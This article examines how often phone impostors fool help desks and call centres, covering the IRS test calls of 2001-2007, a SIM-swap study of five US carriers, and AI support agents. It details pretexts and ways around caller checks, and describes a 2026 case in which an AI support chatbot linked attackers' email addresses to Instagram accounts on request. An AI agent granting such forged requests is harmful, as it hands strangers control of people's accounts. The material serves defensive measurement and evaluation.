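# How often phone impostors succeed against company staff, and what that says about AI agents

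## What a vishing success rate counts

In vishing, short for voice phishing, a caller claims a false identity or authority to get someone to give out information or take an action. Auditors, academics, security firms and contest organizers have all measured how often company staff comply, and their results range from about 1% to 100%. More recently, researchers have tried similar false claims on AI agents, which are language models that can act through tools, for instance by changing an account or sending an email. Whether the agents can be compared with the human figures depends on what each figure counts.

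Suppose an impostor calls the IT help desk of an insurance company and says he is Martin Oakes, a claims adjuster. He says he is at an airport, has lost his phone, and needs his email before he boards, so he asks the technician to reset his password. The technician asks for his employee number, the caller reads one out, and the technician resets the password and tells him the new one. The real Oakes is at his desk, and some months earlier he had posted a photo of his badge online with the number visible.

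Every measurement of vishing has the same six parts as this call. The *caller* is a stranger to the company. His *pretext*, the false story and identity that justify the request, is the stranded adjuster. The *person called* is a technician whose job is to help people who cannot log in. The *request* is a password reset, the *check* is the employee number, and the *outcome* is an account under a stranger's control. A tester who changes any one of these should expect a different success rate. If the technician had sent a code to a phone already on file for Oakes, the same caller with the same story would probably have failed.

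Security people call such checks caller authentication. Kosinski's *Scam (increasingly) likely* lists several that Stephanie Carruthers, who runs mock attacks for IBM's clients, has encountered: code words that the company changes regularly, a manager who vouches for the caller, and one-time passwords sent to a device registered beforehand. None is foolproof on its own. At one client, her team talked an employee into revealing the current code word.

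### Who phones whom

Published figures on vishing come from three different situations, and headlines tend to run them together.

In a call to an employee, the impostor poses as the help desk, payroll or head office and targets someone whose job doesn't involve verifying callers. That person usually has no record to check the caller against and no script to follow. The best defense is to hang up and dial the help desk's known number.

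In a call to the help desk, as in the Oakes call, the impostor poses as an employee. The technician expects to hear from colleagues who are locked out, and has a staff directory and often a written procedure.

An impostor who phones a call center poses as a customer. A call center is a staffed line for customers or the public, so its staff talk to strangers all day. They have the customer's record on the screen, and checking a caller's identity is a routine part of their job. Only tests in which the caller poses as a customer to such staff measure call centers in the strict sense. A study of office workers who gave their passwords to a fake technician shows how office workers respond, not how call center staff do.

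US bank regulators make the same distinction. *Authentication and Access to Financial Institution Services and Systems* (2024), guidance from the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), lists customer call centers and internal IT help desks as separate places where a bank should look for risks. It also defines "customers" as the consumers and businesses that use digital banking, and "users" as the employees, board members, outside firms and devices with access to the bank's own systems.

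The same criminals use all three. The FBI's *Scattered Spider* (2023), an advisory that the bureau and its partner agencies updated in July 2025, describes a group whose members have posed as help desk staff to get login codes from employees, and as employees to get password resets from help desks. They have also persuaded mobile carriers to move a victim's phone number to a SIM card they controlled, which is customer impersonation. The Center for Internet Security's *Vishing* describes both help desk versions in attacks on US organizations. The attacker may well want control of an account each time, but the person who has to stop him has different information and a different duty to be helpful in each case.

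### Attempts and outcomes

A *false acceptance* occurs when a person or an AI agent grants an impostor's request. A *success rate* is the number of false acceptances divided by the number of attempts, and both numbers can be counted in more than one way.

Records of real crimes rarely show how many impostors called or how many succeeded. The Center for Internet Security points out that when a help desk employee resets a login for an impostor, the activity looks authorized to security software. Some successes therefore go unnoticed, and few companies count the impostors who gave up. Most success rates therefore come from tests, in which the caller counts both attempts and successes.

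An attempt can be a person on the tester's list, an answered call, a conversation long enough for the caller to make the request, or a whole company. The outcome can be a harmless fact (such as which web browser the company uses), a link the employee opened, a credential the employee gave away, or a change to an account.

In this invented example, a tester phones 200 help desk technicians once each, 20 at each of ten companies. Half of them answer. Of those 100, 40 hang up or say they have another call before the tester makes a request, which leaves 60 conversations. In 30 of these, the technician names the software that staff use to connect from home. Of those 30, 24 also open a link, 12 of the 24 then read out a login code, and 6 of the 12 then replace the phone number on an employee's account.

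| Outcome | Technicians | Of 200 people targeted | Of 100 calls answered | Of 60 conversations held | Companies with at least one, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless fact | 30 | 15% | 30% | 50% | 9 (90%) |
| Link opened | 24 | 12% | 24% | 40% | 8 (80%) |
| Credential given | 12 | 6% | 12% | 20% | 6 (60%) |
| Account changed | 6 | 3% | 6% | 10% | 4 (40%) |

"3% of staff fell for it" and "the attack worked at 90% of companies" are thus both true of the same week of calls. A criminal with a long list and a cheap dialer cares about the rate per person targeted, while a security chief who knows that one bad reset is enough for a breach may care about the rate per company. Conversations look like the natural base for judging the technicians themselves, but some of the 40 who hung up early did so because they suspected a scam. A rate based on conversations leaves them out, which makes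 the staff look more gullible than they are.

Pollsters have had the same problem defining a survey's response rate, which also compares the people who cooperated with the people someone tried to reach. For a long time nearly every researcher had their own formula, and the literature often treated response, cooperation and completion rates as the same thing, according to *Response Rates* (2022), an overview from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR). A trade council first attempted a common definition in the early 1980s. AAPOR completed that work with *Standard Definitions*, which was first published in 1998 and reached its tenth edition in 2023.

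The standard has separate rates for separate steps. According to the summary on the evaluation blog AEA365, the contact rate is the share of all cases in which the interviewer reached a responsible member of the household, and the cooperation rate is the share of contacted, eligible cases that ended in an interview. By analogy, the invented test has a contact rate of 50% and a cooperation rate of 6% to 30%, depending on which outcome is counted. Vishing testers do not appear to have an agreed standard like this, so readers have to work out the fraction behind a figure from the description of the test, if there is one.

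A 2019 experiment shows how much the success rate depends on who is counted. In *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*, Tu, Doupé and colleagues (2019) had an automatic dialer play a recorded scam message to 3,000 work phones of university staff and faculty. The great majority of the calls reached voicemail. 256 people pressed 1 to continue, and 148 pressed at least one key when the recording asked for the last four digits of their Social Security number. In a short survey straight afterwards, 35 said that the scam had convinced them. The 148 are 4.9% of the 3,000 phones called but 58% of the 256 people who pressed 1. Who counts as having "answered" is also unclear, since 112 recipients called the number back later and heard the same recording.

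Tu and colleagues found the numerator harder to settle. To protect the people they called, they had recorded only that somebody pressed a key, not which key, and a few recipients later said they had typed a false number. Counting all 148 would have overstated the scam's success, while counting only the 35 would have left out everyone who fell for it and then skipped the survey. They instead subtracted from the 148 the 37 people who said the scam had not convinced them, which left 111 "possibly tricked", or 3.7% of the phones. This is a sensible compromise, but it still counts as tricked anyone who saw through the message, typed a false number and hung up before the survey.

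Partial compliance raises a similar problem. *A Framework for Predicting Phishing Websites using Neural Networks* (2011) includes a small test in which colleagues phoned 50 employees of a bank and tried to get the login details of their personal online accounts through friendly chat. Sixteen gave both user name and password, eight gave the user name but refused to give the password, and 26 gave nothing. The success rate is 32% if only a full login counts and 48% if a user name is enough. An attacker cannot log in with a user name alone, but can use it to sound convincing on the next call.

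Scattered Spider's methods suggest that small disclosures deserve some weight. The FBI describes attacks in which the callers first learn what steps a help desk requires for a reset, then collect details about a particular employee over more calls, and finally call to get the reset itself. Most of these calls yield only minor facts, but together they lead to the takeover of an account.

Success rates are often published without an explanation of what they are a percentage of. Carruthers told Kosinski that when her team phones clients' help desks to get an employee's password reset, it has been successful "every single time". She seems to be counting clients or campaigns, and the article doesn't give the number of calls. A team that can keep calling until somebody gives in can succeed at every client even if most of its calls fail. AARP, the US association for older people, cited tests by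 the firm Social-Engineer LLC when it reported that more than half of people hand over compromising information on such calls. That figure covers only the people who answered.

A test can also miss a successful attack. Carruthers does not ask for passwords over the phone, because training has taught employees to refuse. Instead, she tells them to keep the password to themselves and type it into a website, which she controls. A tester who counted only spoken passwords would record that call as a refusal. Verizon's 2026 breach report, by contrast, gives a median click rate for phone-based simulations (harmless imitation attacks on a company's own staff), according to Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026). That rate counts employees who opened a link, whether or not they then typed anything into the page.

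### The cost of saying no

If a phone line refuses every caller, impostors have a success rate of zero, whichever denominator the tester picks. But the line is useless, because it also refuses callers who are entitled to what they ask for. When a person or an AI agent turns away such a caller, the error is a *false refusal*, the opposite of a false acceptance.

Engineers who test identity systems have long reported two error rates together. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines the *false accept rate (FAR)* as the share of false identity claims that a system wrongly confirms. NIST defines the *false reject rate* as the share of truthful claims that the system wrongly denies. The first rate is calculated over impostors and the second over honest claimants, so readers cannot infer the second from the first.

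If a help desk gets 1,000 calls in a month and 10 are from impostors, granting every request produces 10 false acceptances and no false refusals, while refusing every request produces no false acceptances and 990 false refusals. Requiring a code sent to the caller's registered phone might stop 9 of the 10 impostors, but it might also turn away 50 honest employees who have lost or replaced the phone. Those refusals are hard to avoid because people tend to call a help desk when they lack their usual means of proving who they are, and Oakes's story about the lost phone works as a pretext because genuine callers tell it too.

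When software scores each identity claim, the designer can move a threshold to balance letting impostors in against shutting real users out. For unlocking a phone, NIST suggests that a good setting might let a stranger in once in 10,000 tries and shut the owner out once in 100,000. Managers make the same tradeoff when they add a question to technicians' scripts or remove one. A better check, unlike a stricter one, can reduce both errors.

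A test that consists only of impostor calls, as the university and bank experiments did, cannot detect false refusals. This matters little when the people called have no duty to serve the caller, since an employee who hangs up on a fake tax official loses nothing. But help desk and call center staff also have to serve genuine callers, and such a test doesn't measure whether they do.

### When software takes the call

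Companies now use AI agents on these same phone lines. An agent that takes calls from customers or staff hears who the caller claims to be and what they want, and it may have a tool that can grant the request. It has to decide on the request or transfer the caller, and it can make the same two mistakes as human staff.

One large-scale case has already occurred. According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to the attorney general of Nebraska, the company discovered on May 31, 2026, that strangers were resetting the passwords of Instagram accounts through an AI-assisted support tool for people who had lost access. SecurityWeek reported that the attackers simply asked the chatbot to link their own email address to the account they wanted. Meta wrote that the tool had worked as intended and blamed a bug in separate code that should have compared the address with the one on file.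 Although the cause makes no difference to the account's owner, it matters a great deal when grading the model, because a careful technician with a broken lookup screen would have failed in the same way.

Meta reported a total of 20,225 people in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices*. This total covers accounts that lacked a second login step and that an outsider had probably entered, so it leaves out resets that a second login step made harmless. Meta calls the count an upper bound because some of the people who used the tool were the rightful owners. The letter doesn't include the number of attempts, so we can't calculate a success rate from it.

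Tests can supply the missing denominator, but a score still needs a comparison. If an agent grants 5 of 100 forged requests, it does worse than the trained staff who would otherwise take the calls if they grant 2, and better if they grant 30. Evaluators therefore look for a *human baseline*, the measured performance of people on the same task. For a phone line that serves the public, they also need a human baseline for false refusals.

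The phrase "the same task" rules out many comparisons. Whether a lecturer presses four keys for a recorded voice has little bearing on an agent that guards customer accounts behind an identity check. The denominators also differ. Software answers every call, so an agent's success rate is the same whether it is calculated per target or per answered call. A human rate that counts unanswered calls as failed attacks makes staff look more careful than they are when compared with an agent.

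## Government test calls to US tax office staff, 2001 to 2007

In 2001, 2004 and 2007, callers posing as the computer help desk phoned staff of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency, and asked them to change their passwords. The callers worked for the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), an independent office that audits the IRS. In 2001, 71 of the 100 people called complied, compared with 35 of 100 in 2004 and 61 of 102 in 2007. TIGTA concluded that staff had improved and then slipped back, which is a natural reading because the employer and the callers' story stayed much the same. However, the details of the tests allow other explanations.

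In each test, the caller said he was trying to fix a network problem and asked the employee to switch temporarily to a password he suggested. The problem was fictitious, as TIGTA (2002) told a congressional subcommittee. The caller never had to ask for the existing password, so an employee who had learned never to tell anyone her password could comply without doing so. He would still know the new password because he had chosen it. IBM's mock attackers get around the same rule when they have employees type a password into a website.

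IRS rules covered the request. According to TIGTA's *While Progress Has Been Made, Managers and Employees Are Still Susceptible* (2005), the audit report on the 2004 test, staff could not share a password with anyone, whatever that person's position, and could accept one only in a sealed envelope. All staff had to acknowledge the rules before getting access to any system, and again every year.

A caller with a username and password still had to reach the network. TIGTA thought the agency's outer defenses reduced the danger from outsiders, and worried more about a disgruntled employee using the same trick on a colleague. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2005), in *Social Engineering and the IRS*, commented that two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, would significantly mitigate the problem. The test measured how many people gave away a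 credential, and the share of accounts that a stranger could have entered from outside was presumably lower.

### How the auditors chose 100 people

For the 2004 test, the auditors started from a list of 68,083 employees who had network access that November. The list excluded the two organizations that ran the agency's computers and handled its security. The auditors drew a *judgmental* sample of 100 from the list, meaning they chose the people themselves rather than at random. They chose 100 to match the 2001 test and because the available staff could finish that many calls in one or two days. They ran the test in December from an office in Walnut Creek, California. Beforehand, they told the deputy commissioner for operations support about the test and asked for help keeping the calls a surprise.

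A sample like this is enough to show that a weakness exists. If 35 people at a tax agency will give a stranger a working login within two days, the agency has a problem, whatever the rate among the other 67,983. The auditors could also learn from the conversations how the deception worked, which they couldn't have learned from a percentage alone.

The sample does not support an estimate for the whole workforce, because the auditors did not choose it at random and their report doesn't explain how they chose it. Without that randomness, a statistician can't calculate how far the sample's rate is likely to be from the rate among everyone on the list. If the auditors mostly chose people in a few large offices, the 35% describes those offices. The sample also excluded technology and security staff, who would probably have been harder to fool, so including them might have lowered the rate.

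The Senate Finance Committee's *Baucus Concerned With Computer Security Violations at IRS*, a press memo about the 2007 test, applied the 60% rate to the agency's 100,000 employees and contractors and concluded that almost 60,000 of them were susceptible to hackers. The same calculation for 2004 would give about 24,000 of the 68,083 people on that year's list. Neither projection is reliable without a random sample. TIGTA's own summary of the 2007 test for Congress made no such projection and didn't describe how the auditors chose the 102 people they tested.

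The definition of an attempt is also slightly uncertain. TIGTA referred to employees "contacted", and two of the totals are exactly 100, which suggests that the callers kept dialing until they had spoken to that many people. If so, the success rates are per conversation, and an attacker who dialed 100 names once each would have collected fewer than 35 logins.

### What employees gave as their reasons

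In 2004, the auditors told employees after the call that it had been a test. The audit report lists five reasons the 35 employees gave for complying, but not how many gave each one.

Some staff had not known about such deceptions or about the password rules. Some were willing to help once the caller mentioned the help desk. Others were having network trouble, so the call made sense to them. A caller can't plan for that, but one who phones many people will reach some who are having trouble. Because the test lasted only one or two days, an outage at a large office that week would have raised the rate of compliance without any change in how careful the staff were.

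The remaining two reasons are more troubling because they came from employees who had been suspicious. Some questioned the caller's identity and looked for his name in the agency's email address book. They didn't find it, because the auditors had made it up, but they changed their passwords anyway. The check had given the right result, but these employees seem to have lacked a firm rule about what to do next. A name can be missing from a directory for innocent reasons, such as the person being a new hire, and refusing meant telling a probable colleague, who was still on the line, that they didn't believe him.

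Others hesitated and asked their managers, who told them to go ahead. The common advice to ask a manager when in doubt only helps if the manager is better placed to judge than the employee, and these managers were probably relying on secondhand accounts of the calls. In each case the caller had in effect fooled two people, although the total of 35 presumably counts only the one who changed a password. These employees were already suspicious, so training them to be more suspicious would not have helped much.

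It is unclear how many of the 35 knew they were breaking a rule. According to the audit report, "some managers and employees" admitted they knew, but TIGTA's spokesman, Louis Garcia, told Datamation that "most everyone knew they weren't supposed to do it." Neither account is certain, because people who have just failed an inspector's test may choose their answers carefully. But if Garcia was right, ignorance of the rule explains little. That undercuts TIGTA's March 2002 report to Congress, which blamed the 71% in the first test on the agency's failure to train employees in their security obligations.

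### Eight people who checked

The third round of calls began in March 2007, according to Mercury News' *Cybercrime and protection* (2007). The 61 people who complied included managers and a contractor, CBS News' *Official* reported that August. Only eight of the 102 people called contacted anyone to verify or report the caller. Those called could have contacted the audit team, TIGTA's investigators or the agency's computer security organization, according to a passage quoted in HotHardware's *IRS Vulnerable To Social Engineering*. IRS security rules required staff to report suspicious calls, according to Journal of Accountancy's *TIGTA* (2007).

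Forty-one people did not comply, and even if all eight who contacted security were among them, at least 33 refused without telling anyone there. A refusal protects only one account because the caller can dial the next number, whereas a quick report gives the security office a chance to warn everyone else. After the 2004 test, the IRS emailed all employees an alert within two days. In a real attack, it could have sent that email after the first call if someone had reported it.

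The 2004 audit report says that employees contacted the audit manager and the agency's incident response center during and after the calls, but not how many did. The published results therefore don't show whether staff became less likely to report the calls between 2004 and 2007 or seldom reported them in either year.

### Did staff improve and then relapse?

TIGTA described the 2004 result as "about a 50 percent improvement" on 2001, meaning that the share of employees who complied had fallen by about half. It called the IRS's efforts to raise awareness noteworthy. In 2007, according to CBS News, TIGTA concluded that the corrective actions taken after the two earlier tests "have not been effective". The inspector general, J. Russell George, found the 2007 result especially disturbing because the IRS had taken many steps to make employees more careful.

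Differences this large would rarely arise by chance between random samples of 100, so they probably reflect a real change, though not necessarily in how cautious the staff were.

| | August 2001 | December 2004 | From March 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who phoned | A contractor | TIGTA auditors | TIGTA auditors |
| What counted as complying | Agreeing to change the password | Giving the username and changing the password | Giving the username and changing the password |
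| Complied | 71 of 100 | 35 of 100 | 61 of 102 |

The fall from 71% to 35% coincided with a change of callers. A contractor made the 2001 calls for TIGTA as part of a penetration test (an authorized attack on the agency's systems to find weaknesses), while TIGTA's own auditors made the 2004 calls. A contractor hired for such work may well have been more practiced than the auditors at sounding like a technician and slower to give up when an employee hesitated.

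The definition of success seems to have become stricter too. TIGTA's accounts of the 2001 test count employees who agreed to change their password and don't mention usernames, whereas the 35 employees counted in 2004 had both given a username and changed their password. An employee who changed the password but refused to give a username could therefore have counted as a success in 2001 and a failure in 2004. The auditors also described their 2004 scenario only as "similar" to the earlier one. Any of these differences could account for part of the fall, even if staff had become no better at spotting impostors.

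Changes in how the tests were run do much less to explain the rebound from 2004 to 2007. Auditors made the calls in both years, and CBS News described the same two-part request. The individual callers may have been better in 2007, or the auditors may have picked more trusting people, but there is no sign of a change in the tests as obvious as the one after 2001.

Timing is a better explanation. The IRS held its Computer Security Awareness Week from November 29 to December 3, 2004, and the auditors phoned in December, so the fake help desk calls came during that week or within four weeks of its end. The 2007 calls started in March. If the campaign made employees careful but its effect wore off within weeks or months, the rate would be low in December 2004 and high in 2007. The 2004 test would then have made employees look more careful than they usually were. Researchers have since run controlled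 experiments on how training fades.

Neglect is a less likely cause. The agency's security chief, Dan Galik, said that it had "re-energized the awareness program" after the 2004 test, according to Computerwoche's *Beyond posters*. It added a staff quiz modeled on the television show *Jeopardy*. The IRS had also told TIGTA that its mandatory annual training would now cover such callers, with examples. Galik was describing his own program, so his account deserves some skepticism. Even so, employees did worse in 2007 than in 2004, although they had probably received more warnings about fake technicians.

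It is also possible that nothing lasting changed. Perhaps 60% to 70% of these employees would have complied in any ordinary month of the period, and 2004 was the exception because of the awareness week, the sample, the callers or some mixture of them. Three results are too few to distinguish this from a real improvement followed by a real relapse. None of the tests had a comparison group of employees who had missed the training, so it is hard to attribute either the fall in compliance or the rebound to the training. The range of results is more trustworthy than the trend. In all three tests, at least a third of the people called went along with a stranger's request. A larger test with random samples and a fixed script, calling some staff shortly before a campaign and others at intervals after it, would be more informative. The IRS planned a more extensive test for fiscal 2008, according to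 Journal of Accountancy.

TIGTA's recommendations became stricter. In 2005 it asked for periodic reminders with realistic examples. By 2007 it also wanted regular internal test calls and an emphasis on disciplining employees whose carelessness led to violations. Nextgov's *IG Report Shows Need for Security Training* (2007) argued that training was the only defense, since firewalls can't stop a persuasive caller. In a SANS Institute comment (2007), Alan Paller, research director of the security training organization, recommended repeated self-tests followed by lessons for those who fail. He said this had reduced the number of victims "rapidly and radically" in New York State.

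The reasons employees gave in 2004 also suggest a simpler safeguard, a rule to hang up and call the help desk's known number. Employees who searched the address book without success would have had a next step, and hesitant employees would not have had to rely on their managers' guesses. Schneier's second login factor would have helped even when employees suspected nothing.

None of the three tests examined how IRS phone representatives verify callers' identities before discussing an account. TIGTA audited this separately and described a significant risk of unauthorized disclosure. An AI agent that controls access to customer accounts does a similar job to these representatives. If it granted 20% of forged requests, its failure rate would be lower than in any of the three tests, but it could still be far worse than the phone representatives it replaced.

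## Impostor calls to phone companies' customer service lines

Hardly anyone has counted how often impostors get past staff whose job includes verifying callers, such as IRS phone representatives. Narayanan and Lee (2022), in *Security policy audits*, wrote that academics had never researched how call centers authenticate callers, although they had worked on one such study themselves, which covered only mobile carriers. Banks are harder to test because a tester needs an account at each one, and they thought a study of banks would probably have to recruit many volunteers.

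Lee, Kaiser and colleagues at Princeton University (2020) came closest to measuring call centers directly. For *An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps*, their research assistants phoned five US carriers 50 times in all, posing as customers who wanted to move their phone number to a new SIM card, and succeeded 39 times.

A SIM card is the chip that ties a phone to its owner's account. The carrier records which card goes with each number, normally one card per number. A customer whose card is lost or damaged can get a new one and give its serial number to a representative, who updates the record. The old card then stops working, and calls and texts go to the new one, often at once and usually within two hours. In a SIM swap attack, an impostor calls posing as the customer and asks the representative to switch the number to a card in the impostor's phone.

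The phone number is useful to the impostor because many websites text login codes to it. Lee and colleagues also opened accounts at 145 websites that use such codes. At 17 of them, an attacker who controlled the phone number could take over an account without knowing the password, because the site would reset the password by text message and then text the login code to the same phone.

### How the calls worked

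The researchers invented ten identities and opened a prepaid account for each one at AT&T, T-Mobile, Verizon, Tracfone and US Mobile. The first three run their own networks, and the other two are virtual carriers, which sell service on other companies' networks. Prepaid plans require no credit check, so the researchers could open accounts under invented identities. According to Lee (2022), in *The Research-Practice Gap in User Authentication*, the team turned on every security option available, including a PIN. They then made calls and sent texts from each account for at least a week to give it a history.

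From May to July 2019, the assistants phoned customer service from other devices, once for each account. They all used the same script, saying that their service kept cutting out, that the SIM card seemed faulty and that they had a new one to try. If the representative asked for something an attacker would not know, the assistant claimed to have forgotten it or gave a wrong answer.

The simulated attacker knew the victim's name and phone number. Lee and colleagues also assumed that he could lure the victim into a phone call and add money to the victim's account before calling customer service.

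The researchers counted a swap as successful only after they had made a test call with the new card in a second phone and checked that the original phone had lost service. The denominator is also clear, because every attempt was a call to staff whose job included such requests. The 50 calls took 40 hours of work, an average of 48 minutes each, so few of the callers can have been approved quickly.

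### What let the callers through

| Carrier | Recently dialed numbers | Last payment details | No check passed | Swap refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| T-Mobile | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Verizon | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tracfone | 0 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| US Mobile | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| All five | 21 | 9 | 9 | 11 |

In 21 of the 39 successful calls, the assistant succeeded by naming numbers that the customer had recently called. T-Mobile asked for only the last four digits of one such number, while Verizon asked for two complete numbers. An attacker can leave the victim a missed call or a message, and if the victim calls back, the attacker's number appears in the call log. In four calls to the three large carriers, the representative accepted a number that had phoned the customer, so the victim would only have had to answer a call from the attacker.

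Nine more calls succeeded because the assistant knew the date or amount of the last payment. The large carriers let anyone top up a prepaid account without proving who they were, so an attacker could buy a refill card in a shop, add the money to the victim's account, and quote that payment to customer service.

Security specialists already knew that criminals could look up or buy the answers to many such questions. Lee and colleagues considered these two checks worse because an outsider can create the right answer.

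The assistants passed no check at all in the other nine successful calls. Six of these were to Tracfone and three to US Mobile.

### One right answer after several wrong ones

AT&T, T-Mobile, Tracfone and Verizon all asked for the PIN first, and the assistants never gave the right one. In all ten T-Mobile calls, the representative then asked for a one-time code sent to the customer's phone, and after that for a recently dialed number. The assistants failed both the PIN and the code, which are good checks, but got the account every time because T-Mobile also accepted a recently dialed number, a poor check.

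The carriers accepted callers who passed any one of their checks. This is convenient for a customer who has forgotten his PIN, but it makes the procedure about as weak as its weakest check. Suppose an impostor has a 1%, 5% and 90% chance of passing three independent checks. If he must pass all three, he succeeds about once in 2,200 calls. If he needs to pass only one, he succeeds 91% of the time, about as often as if the weakest check were the only one.

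The representatives could still have treated wrong answers as a warning, since a caller who doesn't know the PIN and can't read back the code is more likely to be an impostor than one who has failed no checks. Instead, they moved on to the next question. A former telecom risk manager called this a significant finding in *US Telcos Vulnerable to Prepaid SIM Swaps, Say Researchers*, a mostly skeptical review on Commsrisk.

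Lee and colleagues recommended that carriers stop callers from trying one check after another. After a failed check, a carrier could, for example, delay the swap by 24 hours and notify the customer by text or email. A delay seems better than a refusal because a genuine customer who forgot an answer still gets his new card a day later, and a victim has time to object.

Some representatives also helped callers with the answers. One at AT&T revealed the month of the last payment, let the caller guess the day several times, and told him whether he was getting closer. The study lists eight instances at US Mobile in which representatives gave away all or part of the billing address or email address on the account. Typically, the representative offered part of the answer as a hint and said the caller would pass once he remembered the rest. Representatives could give hints because they saw the customer's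 details before verifying the caller, and a hint would seem like ordinary good service to a representative who believed the caller was a forgetful customer.

### Weak procedure and broken procedure

Narayanan and Lee distinguish between bad policies and bad processes. In a SIM swap call, staff can follow a weak procedure or break the procedure they have. The impostor gets the number either way, but only the second failure reveals much about the staff.

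The 30 successes at the large carriers came mostly from weak procedure. The representative asked a question that the company allowed, heard a correct answer and made the change. In four of the swaps, representatives accepted incoming calls in place of outgoing ones. Lee and colleagues thought that representatives had some discretion to do this, so it may or may not have been within the rules. The AT&T representative who coached a caller toward the right date presumably broke the rules.

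In the nine successful attempts at Tracfone and US Mobile, the representatives broke procedure. According to Lee, some forgot to authenticate the caller and others went ahead after the caller had failed, but he doesn't say how many did each. The carriers' software allowed both because it let representatives change an account even if the caller hadn't passed a check.

The virtual carriers never asked anything that the simulated attacker could answer, so representatives should have refused all 20 calls under the rules. They refused 11 and granted nine, a failure rate of 45%. This is the study's best measure of how reliably staff follow a procedure, but it comes from only 20 calls to two companies. The study has no comparable figure for the large carriers. Every call to them ended with a correct answer, so it did not test what their representatives would do with a caller who failed every question.

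The carriers' scores don't reliably show which one was safest. US Mobile looks best because it granted only 3 swaps in 10 calls, but it and Tracfone relied heavily on personal details such as a street address or email address. The simulated attacker didn't have these details. A real attacker could often have found them online or bought them from a data broker, and would then probably have succeeded in some of the 11 calls that failed. Commsrisk considered the virtual carriers' methods the least secure, although those carriers granted the fewest swaps.

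The distinction also affects what an AI agent's score would mean. An agent that followed T-Mobile's 2019 procedure perfectly would have granted all ten swaps, as the human representatives did, so comparing them would show no difference in judgment. At Tracfone, an agent that never skipped a check would have refused all ten calls, but so would the existing staff if the software had blocked the change until the caller passed a check. Lee and colleagues recommended better training but stressed that it would not be enough without technical safeguards.

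### Is 39 of 50 a lower bound?

Lee and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on how often real attackers succeed. Their simulated attacker was indeed weak. The assistants kept to a script and did not fake the victim's caller ID, ask for a manager or use any personal information that a criminal could have bought.

They also called only once per account, whereas a criminal can hang up and try another representative. If each call to Tracfone had an independent 60% chance of success, at least one of three calls would succeed 94% of the time. At US Mobile, with a 30% chance per call, the figure would be 66%. The real figures would be lower if representatives could see notes about earlier failures.

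However, the researchers controlled both the simulated attacker and the victims' accounts. As Lee notes, the attacker had the call logs and the details of the last payment. In 30 of the 39 successes, a real attacker would first have had to get that information, which the experiment assumed he could do. Commsrisk objects that a criminal who tops up an account risks his own money, and that victims may not return a missed call.

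The objection about money is weak because a refill card costs little compared with what an attacker could take from someone's bank account or cryptocurrency, and the attacker needs no cooperation from the victim. The objection about missed calls is stronger. When Tu and colleagues phoned 3,000 university work phones with a recorded scam, only 112 recipients (under 4%) called back. An attacker targeting one person can do better by calling repeatedly or leaving a message about a parcel, and an abusive former partner may already know several numbers that the victim dials. Still, Verizon's representatives wanted two numbers, and nobody measured how often the lure works.

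The count is lower with fewer assumptions. Only nine of the 50 calls, or 18%, succeeded with just a name and a phone number. Adding the nine that needed a top-up gives 18 calls, or 36%. If half of the remaining 21 lures had worked, the total would be 28 or 29 calls, about 57%. These figures are cautious, because some of the AT&T and Verizon callers who used a dialed number could presumably have used a top-up instead. The 78% success rate assumes that the attacker's preparations have already worked. It may well be a lower bound for patient criminals who call several times, but the study doesn't establish that.

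These untested assumptions affect estimates of crime far more than the measurement of how the call centers responded. The representatives heard a correct answer, and they had no control over whether a real victim would have been fooled.

The result also applies only to prepaid accounts, which made up 21% of US wireless connections at the time. In December 2019 the researchers tested one postpaid account (billed monthly after a credit check) at each of the three large carriers, using team members' real identities. Some of the carriers seemed to have stronger checks for these customers, although AT&T still used recently dialed numbers as one check. Lee and colleagues treat this as anecdotal because they tested only three accounts.

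In 2021, Jessica Rosenworcel, then acting chair of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the carriers, cited the study as showing that four in five US attempts at a SIM swap succeed, according to Lee and colleagues' website. She left out these limits. The fraction is right for the study's 50 calls, but the study didn't sample postpaid accounts, attackers who never prepared or attackers who bribed an employee, all of which are part of real attempts. It also gave US Mobile the same weight as Verizon.

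### What has changed since 2019

The researchers told the carriers and their trade association about the problem in July 2019 and presented the findings in person that September. That month, they also opened one more prepaid account at each of the five carriers and asked for any extra protection against SIM swaps. None of the carriers offered any beyond what the team had already used.

In January 2020, T-Mobile told the researchers that it had stopped using call logs to authenticate customers. That check had let all ten T-Mobile callers through. T-Mobile's statement in Engadget's *Study finds five major US carriers vulnerable to SIM-swapping tactics* (2020) mentioned only prepaid accounts. Two years later, Narayanan and Lee reported that this change was the only fix to result from their reports to the carriers, and they called it partial.

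For over a decade, FCC rules had barred carriers from relying on easily available biographical details or account information to verify callers who asked for records of past calls. The rules didn't extend this ban to callers who wanted to take over a phone number, and carriers in the study accepted such information from them.

The FCC proposed rules in September 2021 and adopted them in November 2023. They require carriers to authenticate customers securely before moving a number to a new device or another carrier, and to notify customers immediately when someone requests such a change (FCC, 2023). Commsrisk's *Delay of New US Rules to Prevent SIM Swap and Port-Out Frauds* lists further requirements, including a process for failed authentication, staff training, records of each SIM change request, and an option for customers to block SIM changes.

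According to HWG's *New rules for SIM change and number port out requests* (2023), carriers must also prevent employees who take customers' calls from seeing protected account data until they have authenticated the caller, so that they can't give hints such as half of a billing address. The rules let carriers choose the authentication method, provided that it is secure and stays so. LexBlog reported that the FCC did not immediately require carriers to tell customers about failed attempts, but asked for further comment on the idea.

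Carriers were due to comply with most of the rules by July 8, 2024. That month the FCC postponed all of them until the White House budget office approved their paperwork requirements. TLP's *FCC Amends SIM Swapping/Port-Out Fraud Compliance Date* (2024) reported that the commission expected approval in late November 2024 at the earliest and had refused a request for a waiver lasting until March 10, 2025.

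The most recent figures are from November 2026, when T-Mobile reported that successful SIM-swap attacks on its customers had fallen by more than 99% since 2022, based on its internal data (EconoTimes, *T-Mobile Reports More Than 99% Fewer Successful Customer SIM-Swap Attacks*). The company credited steps including identity checks and two account features, SIM Protection and Port-Out Protection.

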